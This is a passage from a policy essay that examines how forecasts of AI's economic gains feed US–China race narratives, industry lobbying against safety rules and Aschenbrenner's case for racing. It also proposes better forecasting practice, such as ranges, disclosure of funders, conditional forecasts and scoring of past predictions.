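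The warning resembles Merton's example of two governments that arm because each expects a war. Here the United States would make the first "defensive" move by imposing export controls, and Chinese officials who had mainly wanted AI for factories and hospitals would respond with a crash programme. By Biggs's test, the American belief in a race would be self-fulfilling only if China would not otherwise have started the programme.

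Some of the essayists are more cautious. The historian Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real geopolitical need can, and a politician facing them may adopt the story of a race because it is useful. Harding thinks countries will inevitably compete over AI, and she prefers to compare it with the Space Race, in which diplomacy turned a rivalry into a set of rules. But the United States and the Soviet Union really were racing, so her example supports the more modest claim that rivals can agree on rules while they compete.

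### A largely American story

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the story of the AI race through American politics. It dates Americans' fear of losing that race to 2017, when China published its AI plan.

Technology executives soon used the fear of China to seek public money and oppose regulation. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

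In 2021 a national commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The idea of a sprint to AGI came after that, when some administration officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

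Several of President Trump's officials think AGI is not close. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which gives the United States a reason to sell chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration resumed sales of some Nvidia chips to China around the time it published a plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover. Two administrations therefore adopted nearly opposite chip policies in response to the same race, so the race story alone can't explain either policy.

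Calling the race story American is fair if the story is about a race to AGI with a single winner. But China set its own goal of leading the world in AI.

### China in the lobbyists' case

The best evidence that the race story weakens safeguards comes from lobbying. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website urging Californians to oppose it, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China in 2025, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening.

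OpenAI used the same argument that year when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

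The evidence that the race with China has weakened safeguards is limited. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, David Sacks said that a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed Trump was right to do so. But DeepSeek released the model on the day of the revocation, so the release was a justification for the decision rather than its cause.

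Lobbyists clearly think the China argument works, and they have spent a lot of money on it, but nobody has shown how many votes it has changed. None of the slogans that Transformer quotes includes a growth forecast. The companies warned that China would get ahead without saying what the consequences would be.

### What a growth forecast adds

Fear of a rival's AI can come from a growth forecast, from a forecast of what the machines will be able to do, or from a fear about military power. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, offer a way to separate them. They sort experts into three groups:

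- People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company to build superintelligence to overpower everyone else.
- People who hold the extinction doctrine expect AI to improve just as fast, but think that humanity will lose control of it.
- People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do, while the economy and the balance between states carry on in a recognisable form.

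PwC's and Goldman Sachs' forecasts fit the replacement doctrine, since nothing in their figures implies that one country could disarm another. The first two groups share the same capability forecast but disagree about whether anyone can control the result. A dramatic capability forecast can therefore make one minister want to race and another want to stop, even if neither has seen a growth forecast.

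Growth still matters to power, because a richer country can afford a larger army. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, linked the two when he warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. How much a government should worry about being late depends heavily on whose forecast it believes. The table compares two countries with equal economies that would both grow by 2% a year without AI. It shows how much larger the leader's economy becomes if the other country gets the same boost to growth later, or goes without it for ten years.

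| Extra growth from AI | Rival two months late | Rival two years late | Rival without AI for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points a year (Acemoglu) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 points a year (Goldman Sachs, for the US) | 0.2% | 3% | 16% |
| 28 points a year (Aschenbrenner) | 4% | 62% | 1,030% |

If Acemoglu's forecast or even Goldman Sachs' is right, a two-year delay would make little military difference to a government. A short delay is frightening only if growth is explosive, and people who expect explosive growth have already accepted a dramatic forecast of AI capability.

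Rendall and colleagues worry about uneven growth, but they also mention that rapid growth might make war less likely, because abundance could ease tensions and remove scarcity as a reason to fight.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published online in June 2024, brings all three together. Aschenbrenner had worked on AI safety at OpenAI after researching economic growth. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI systems will soon be able to do an AI researcher's job. Companies could then run millions of copies, which would speed up progress at least tenfold and produce superintelligence within a year or a few years. Applied to science and robotics, superintelligence could raise growth to "30%/year and beyond". He acknowledges that regulation and habit could slow this down, for example if the law still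 required doctors and lawyers to be human.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter, applies this to competition between states. Aschenbrenner writes that within a decade at most, the leader's GDP would "trounce" that of the countries behind it. He compares the leader's military advantage with that of the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Those forces lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqi soldiers. He argues that if superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

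Growth matters less to this argument than the 30% figure suggests. The military case would stand without that figure, because it rests on what AI could do with drones, hacking and missile defence. The whole argument, including the growth, depends on the forecast that AI will soon do AI research. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of mere months might be decisive. That claim depends entirely on capability, since the table shows that two months' lead at 30% growth is worth only about 4% of GDP. Growth would still supply the factories to build interceptors and drones in large numbers, and it gives economists and bankers a familiar way into an otherwise strange argument.

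In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027 and that individual data centres costing $1 trillion might follow by 2030. He wanted the United States to burn more natural gas if necessary and to relax environmental reviews and permit rules for power lines, so that companies would build data centres there rather than in the Middle East. He ended by hinting that shares in chip companies were still undervalued.

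He then acted on the hint by starting an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his own description in Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Transformer reported in 2026 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial interest in the buildout he recommended. That doesn't show he wrote the essay to make money, since someone who sincerely believed it would buy the same shares. The fund is also too small to have caused the boom, because the four largest AI spenders planned to spend $1.5 billion about every eighteen hours in 2026. Aschenbrenner noted in the essay that Nvidia's annual data-centre sales had already risen from about $14 billion to $90 billion. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds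 that the essay's view of electricity as the main bottleneck later became the industry consensus. The essay looks like a good forecast of a boom already under way, though it may have brought in some investors sooner.

Its influence on Washington is harder to judge. In late 2024, after Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The timing is consistent with influence, but Altman's meeting shows that the Manhattan Project comparison was already at least seven years old.

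Aschenbrenner wanted fewer rules for power stations, but he expected that AI developers might have to pause for six months, in the middle of the most dangerous period, to make their systems safe. He thought a country could risk such a pause only if it was well ahead, so he saw beating China as a condition of safety. He considered a treaty too fragile because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

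The weakness in this plan is that China can follow the same advice. If both countries speed up to gain a lead that leaves time for safety, neither gets one, and neither can take the six-month pause without falling behind. Aschenbrenner expected his own programme to make China speed up. He wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet woken up to AGI, and that trillion-dollar clusters and soaring share prices would wake it. He thought this would happen whatever his essay recommended, and he may be right. But by his own account, America was then the only serious competitor in the race he wanted it to win.

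### What Chinese documents emphasise

Chinese policy still seems to treat AI mainly as a way to improve the economy. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer describes the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's strategy, as a plan to spread AI through industry and cope with an ageing population. The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for general AI but does not commit to any. The government has also not centralized control of the country's AI chips, which a state-led sprint would probably require.

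China's leaders have concentrated on getting factories and hospitals to use AI instead of racing. This is evidence against the idea that growth forecasts cause races, because PwC predicted a larger gain for China than for any other region and its leaders talk about AI chiefly in economic terms. It also fits Jeffrey Ding's view that a country gains most by spreading a technology widely, and suggests that officials who think about GDP will worry more about adoption than about AGI.

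There are two reasons not to read too much into the documents. China might have a secret programme, which would not appear in them. Chinese companies may also emphasise cheap, practical AI because American controls have left them short of advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says this approach suits a country with strong industry, plenty of industrial data and mid-level talent. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. With more chips and money, they might behave much more like their American rivals.

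The most serious reply to the critics is that China may start racing even if it isn't doing so now. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American controls provoke Chinese countermeasures and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, whereas Aschenbrenner concluded that it should win one, but both assume that American policy can change Beijing's intentions.

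The evidence is mixed. China released a cautious five-year plan more than three years after American controls began, so the controls hadn't produced an open sprint to AGI by then. But talk of a race seems to have made cooperation harder. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its plan, which began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant remarked that this made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American policy could undo progress towards an international framework for AI safety. One participant's remark is thin evidence, but it matches the critics' prediction that one side's rhetoric weakens advocates of caution on the other.

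### The price of a safeguard

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the argument for cutting safeguards on its own terms. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. It depends on three promises:

1. Speed will give a country a lasting lead.
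2. Rules slow innovation down significantly.
3. Being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri counters the first promise by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Companies have also made this promise to investors. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic fundraising document in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". But in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on a new theoretical physics test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

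The shrinking gap can also support the case for racing. Someone who believes AGI is a year away will think a close rival makes every month matter more, so Abiri's figure won't reassure them. The figure is a better reply to people who expect ordinary economic competition, where a lead that disappears in a year is worth little.

Abiri's case against the second promise relies mostly on evidence from environmental rules. He argues that such rules often help innovation and credits them with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. But a research review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that environmental rules cost industry less than it feared, but not that they usually speed it up. A rule that makes a company wait three months before releasing a model also works differently from a limit on exhaust fumes.

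On the third promise, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, and biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, he thinks companies would release systems that nobody could control. His argument is strongest on this promise, because a rival's model can also be stolen or copied, and the danger doesn't stay in the country that dropped its rules.

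Growth forecasts could be used in this dispute to estimate what a safety rule would cost. When Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", he gave no such estimate. PwC, Goldman Sachs and Anthropic don't include one in their headline forecasts either, but anyone can make a rough one. If a rule delayed all of AI's gains by three months, and AI adds 0.07 points a year to growth, as Acemoglu expects, an American economy of $30 trillion would lose about $5 billion a year while the gains are arriving. The loss would be about $50 billion at the 0.7 points implied by Goldman Sachs' 7%, and about $1.3 trillion in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, when growth is about 13 points above normal.

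The same delay therefore appears to cost about 250 times as much in the extreme scenario as under Acemoglu's forecast. A lobbyist could use this against a safeguard without mentioning China, and this is probably the most direct way for a growth forecast to weaken one.

Whether a delay is worth its cost also depends on how much it lowers the chance of disaster. Suppose a disaster would destroy ten years' worth of GDP. A delay that costs 3% of one year's GDP is then worth accepting if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the economy stays three months behind for ten years, the delay has to lower the chance by about 3 points, which is a demanding standard for a single test. However, AI that can raise growth to 15% can presumably also do far more damage than AI that raises it by 0.07 points, so the higher forecast implies larger losses from both the delay and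 the disaster. A lobbyist who cites only the losses from delay leaves out the greater damage a disaster could do.

PwC's best scenario for 2035 supports keeping safeguards, because its 15% gain depends on companies behaving responsibly. Anyone who treats the 15% as a forecast has therefore accepted that safeguards are good for growth.

### High forecasts alongside calls for restraint

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic told economists and officials at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, the figure from Anthropic's extreme scenario. In the text he published in his newsletter, *Import AI*, he also called for "unusual and serious rules" for the technology and the companies building it. He said humanity would need to go slowly with AI and "pace or otherwise control its development", and that people could lose control of it if they let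 it do AI research without great care.

In the speech, Clark used the size of the change as his reason for caution, which shows that a large growth forecast doesn't always come with a call to hurry. He had been less bullish in the 2025 podcast *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, where he predicted growth of 3 to 5% a year and doubted the 20 to 30% that others expected. The podcast figure was a prediction and the one in the speech was a scenario, but his opinion of what AI might do had plainly risen, and he was still asking for restraint.

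Clark also urged governments to invest in laboratories, robots and scientific equipment, and said the countries that developed this supply chain would be "the ones that will benefit the most". This language is competitive, but he added that more countries could take part than in the data-centre boom, including poor ones that supply raw materials. He said he had spent ten years advising governments to build power and data centres, and that not many had listened. If a co-founder of a leading AI company couldn't persuade most governments with forecasts of AI's capabilities, PwC's growth forecast probably didn't persuade many more.

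Anthropic sells AI, so an audience might discount both the speech's forecast and its request for guardrails. A $44 trillion economy would be a large market for Anthropic's products, and rules can favour a company that already has a large safety staff. Journalists reported the forecast and shortened the rest of the speech. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported that output could "nearly double" from $30 trillion, although that would be a rise of 47%. It gave the request for guardrails one sentence.

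Governments also made some moves towards restraint that autumn. On 29 September, the same month Anthropic published its scenarios, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office said that Britain would pursue an agreement on human oversight and independent checks during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

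Neither the US nor the British government has given up on growth or on winning the AI race. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes the president telling foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. High forecasts evidently don't prevent governments from asking for safeguards, but the safeguards might have been binding if ministers had expected less from AI.

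Burnham justified his proposal with a forecast of capability, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The same prospect led Aschenbrenner to call for a race. The accord's auditors will be easier to judge than Burnham's proposal, since the six companies have until 31 December to hire them.

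## What forecasters can do about the effects of their own forecasts

People who publish growth forecasts can't control what governments do with them, but they choose the wording, the headline number and what to disclose. The argument for holding them partly responsible for the results is that people should prevent foreseeable harm when doing so takes little effort, and forecasters can foresee how readers will use a figure and easily prevent much of the misuse.

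### Whether forecasters are responsible

Some effects are easy to foresee because the publisher wants them. In *Sizing the prize*, PwC introduced a series of reports meant to help companies "create a clear and compelling business case for AI investment", and told companies in fast-adopting industries that they would have to move quickly. PwC also foresaw that readers would mistake its result for a growth forecast, since it included a box warning them not to. A race between governments is much harder to foresee, and the evidence that growth forecasts cause one is thin. Forecasters therefore have a clearer duty to prevent misunderstanding than to prevent a race.

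Some preventive steps are harder than others. Writing "could" instead of "will" takes no extra work, but it gets a consultancy less attention, and attention is part of why consultancies publish. Testing a forecast takes time. PwC published its headline forecast in June 2017, promised to stress-test the assumptions later, and released the results in February 2018. If it had waited for those results, it would have missed its launch at the World Economic Forum's meeting in China.

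A forecaster might reply that her job is to be accurate and that readers are responsible for their own decisions, just as nobody blames a meteorologist who correctly forecast sunshine for the crowds on the beach. This is a good reply when readers understood the forecast, but it doesn't excuse a forecaster whose wording misled them. On this view, forecasters owe readers an accurate idea of what they believe, but they don't have to steer what readers do next.

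### Rewriting the $15.7 trillion headline

Journalists were not the only people who turned PwC's "could be up to" into "will be". BRCC's *Global GDP will be 14% higher in 2030*, a copy of a PwC press release on a chamber of commerce's website, begins with the sentence "Global GDP will be 14% higher in 2030 as a result of AI". The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017) has almost the same sentence. If journalists copy a press release this closely, they might copy an accurate one too. An accurate version could read:

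> If companies adopt AI as fast as PwC assumes, the world economy in 2030 could be about 14% larger than it would be without new AI ($130 trillion instead of $114 trillion, at 2016 prices). If adoption takes ten years longer, the gain would be about 10%. Some of the gain may only replace growth that older technologies no longer provide. PwC, which sells advice on AI, expects every region to gain but has not estimated how much of the gain depends on being ahead.

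Comparing growth with and without new AI makes the gain easier to judge. World growth would average 4.0% a year with fast adoption, 3.7% with slow adoption and 3.0% with no new AI. Readers who see those rates will probably be less excited than readers who are told that AI is worth more than the combined output of China and India, though both descriptions come from the same calculation.

The rewrite loses that memorable comparison and is far too long for a headline. A newspaper could print "AI could make the world economy 10–14% larger in 2030 than without it, PwC estimates", but that would leave out the reasons for doubt and PwC's commercial interest.

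Readers could also mistake the 10–14% range for a margin of error. It covers only the tests that PwC chose to run, all of which lowered the gain. PwC's economists didn't vary their estimate of how much AI raises productivity, and they called $11.2 trillion the "minimum" across their scenarios, which readers could take for the lowest plausible gain. Acemoglu's estimate for the United States is 0.7%. The rewritten headline describes PwC's calculation more accurately than the original but could make the result look more certain. A sentence on how widely other economists disagree would fix this, but a consultancy has little reason to add one.

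### Ranges and probabilities

The Ada Lovelace Institute's May 2026 briefing on AI in British public services recommends ranges for the same reason. Markson reports that the institute wants researchers to show variation and not "project false precision". Its own researchers also advise combining several methods, measuring the quality of services as well as time saved, and accepting that a tool may help in one office and hinder in another. Parker, who works at the institute, gives the example of AI tools that write up social workers' conversations. A single figure for the hours saved would leave out the effects of how managers use that time. Some managers implied that they might give each social worker more cases, which could drive staff to leave.

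People often quote only one number from a forecast's range. The headline of Cyprus Mail's *AI could boost global GDP by 15 per cent by 2035* (2025) gives only the best of PwC's three scenarios, as does the headline of PwC's own press release. A forecaster who expects newspapers to print one number can at least choose which one, such as an average weighted by each scenario's probability. If PwC thought its best scenario had a 20% chance, the middle one 50% and the worst 30%, the average gain would be 7.3%, about half the number in the headline.

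PwC would have to attach probabilities to its scenarios first, but Sarma and colleagues advise government planners not to spend time debating precise probabilities. They compare artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they think it unlikely. This is good advice for contingency plans, because a plan takes little work to write. A treasury, however, needs at least a rough probability to decide how much money to commit.

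Probabilities also help answer the objection that modest forecasts leave governments unprepared. Sarma and colleagues point out that new retraining programmes and stronger unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will be too late. Suppose such a programme costs $20 billion in advance and would save $200 billion if AI advanced rapidly. It is worth building if the chance of rapid progress is above 10%. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put that chance at 14% by 2030, so on these numbers the government should build it. A government that saw only their median forecast of 2.5% growth would have no reason to build it, while one that saw only Anthropic's extreme scenario might think almost any amount of spending justified. Preparing too much can also do harm, which Sarma and colleagues note is easy to overlook because nobody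 can count the innovations that a premature rule prevented.

### Measuring the contested share

A forecast that separated shared gains from contested ones would bear most directly on race dynamics. PwC's economists already had a model that could have helped, which divides the world into seven regions that trade with one another. In their slow-adoption test, they delayed adoption by ten years in every region. They could also have delayed it in only one.

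If delaying AI adoption in North America alone cut its gain by $1 trillion and raised the other regions' combined gains by $0.1 trillion, only a tenth of North America's loss would have gone to competitors. The rest would be output that nobody produced. A minister who saw this would have a reason to remove obstacles to adoption, but little reason to fear China.

The test could also show the opposite. If the other regions gained $0.9 trillion, an honest forecaster would have to publish that result too, although it might encourage a race. A model of GDP also would not settle the argument about military power.

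### Forecasts that depend on policy

Sarma and colleagues think that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. Telling a minister that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help her if she wants to know whether a new law would cut that to 10%. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies.

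The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked economists to forecast the effects of six policies, including universal basic income and a tax on computing. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected retraining to add roughly 2.8 million Americans to the workforce by 2030, and universal basic income to cut workforce participation by two percentage points. They expected retraining to add as much growth as a "Manhattan Project for AI", so a politician who wants growth could pursue it through retraining, which threatens nobody.

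Unlike the other proposals, publishing conditional forecasts would make forecasts more influential. According to Parker, the British government's £45 billion estimate of savings informed the 2025 Spending Review's commitment to invest more in digital technology and AI, but the estimate didn't show officials how much to spend or on what. A conditional forecast can guide those choices too, so mistakes in it could do more damage. In the IMF paper *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) estimate that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together raise the output gains from AI by two-thirds. A lobbyist could use this estimate against a safety rule far more easily than PwC's world total, even though it doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the skills or account for accidents that a rule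 might have prevented.

Conditional forecasts are still useful, because ministers will change rules whether or not they have forecasts. But a forecaster who estimates what a rule costs should also estimate the harm it prevents, or state beside the figure that the model leaves that harm out.

### Disclosure and independent checks

Forecasters can say who paid for a forecast in one sentence. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody did this for FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI. OpenAI had funded the test and could see most of the problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. PwC's 2025 press release lists its alliances with Microsoft, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic as good news for clients. PwC could have put the same list beside the 15% figure as a disclosure, though readers would still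 have to decide how much to discount the figure.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own report shows how hard this has become: they disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it, while people directed, checked and revised the text.

They recommend that outsiders rerun influential models, challenge their assumptions and compare their predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate research. Outsiders can't fully do this for PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast because PwC treats part of its evidence as proprietary, including the reasons behind its expected timing for each use of AI. PwC's economists acknowledge that very few models of the kind they used have been validated against historical experience.

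Anyone checking a forecast should examine its methods as well as its arithmetic. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* describes the institute's concern that researchers now ask language models which tasks language models can do, as Public First did for Microsoft. Parker criticises surveys that ask workers how much time AI saved them but don't let them answer that the task took longer. In May 2026 she reported that the British government was setting up an AI Economics Institute, modelled on its AI Security Institute. The new institute could do this work if ministers let it criticise figures they favour.

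### Scoring old forecasts

Parker also complains of "limited accountability for whether promises ultimately come true". Nobody can check PwC's $15.7 trillion estimate, because nobody will observe the same world without new AI, but PwC could score some of the forecasts behind it now. Its experts judged when the average company in a developed economy would adopt each of nearly 300 uses of AI: within three years, in three to seven years, or later. The first two deadlines had passed by the end of 2024. PwC could publish how many of the uses due by then were adopted on time, which would require no model of the economy.

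AGI forecasters have a similar difficulty because the event they predict hasn't happened. Sarma and colleagues suggest scoring them on questions that will have answers within six to 24 months. They describe an experiment in which machine-learning researchers and skilled general forecasters predicted AI's scores on standard tests, and both groups underestimated its progress. By the second year the researchers' predictions had improved, but the general forecasters' were still too low. Scoring seems to help some people learn, and readers can use the scores to judge whom to trust in the meantime.

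Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because a forecast of growth under rapid progress can be tested only if rapid progress happens. The economists thought that unlikely by 2030, so their forecasts for that scenario will probably never be tested. Their unconditional forecasts can be tested either way, which is a good reason to publish both kinds.

### Shading a forecast, and rivals who won't

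A forecaster who publishes a lower number than she believes because she fears a race can mislead governments and lose their trust. Suppose she expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and publishes 0.5. Treasuries that trust her will prepare for too small a change. If officials find out, they may triple her next forecast and plan for 1.5 when she honestly expects 0.5. Exaggerating to frighten governments into preparing would damage trust in the same way. Putting a central estimate in the headline instead of the highest one is honest, provided she believes it. If she thinks publication will change growth, she can include that effect in her forecast and explain how.

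The hardest objection is that rivals will publish anyway. If PwC made its headline more modest, newspapers could quote a rival's larger figure, so no single forecaster can do much to calm a race. This weakens any proposal that depends on lowering public expectations, but not the case for putting a range in the headline, disclosing interests or scoring old forecasts, since each of these makes a forecaster's own figure harder to misread whatever competitors do. Estimating the contested share is worthwhile for the same reason, though it takes more work. Scoring might even give a careful publisher an advantage, but probably a small one, judging by the audience that laughed along with the Gartner analyst about his failed predictions.

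Stronger pressure would have to come from the people who use the figures. Sarma and colleagues address most of their recommendations to governments, research funders and AI laboratories, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote its briefing to help policymakers judge claims. A treasury could bar ministers from quoting any figure for AI's economic gains without a range, a statement of who paid for it and a method that outsiders can check. Under that rule, the British government could not have used its £45 billion estimate in January 2025, because the government had not yet explained the calculation.
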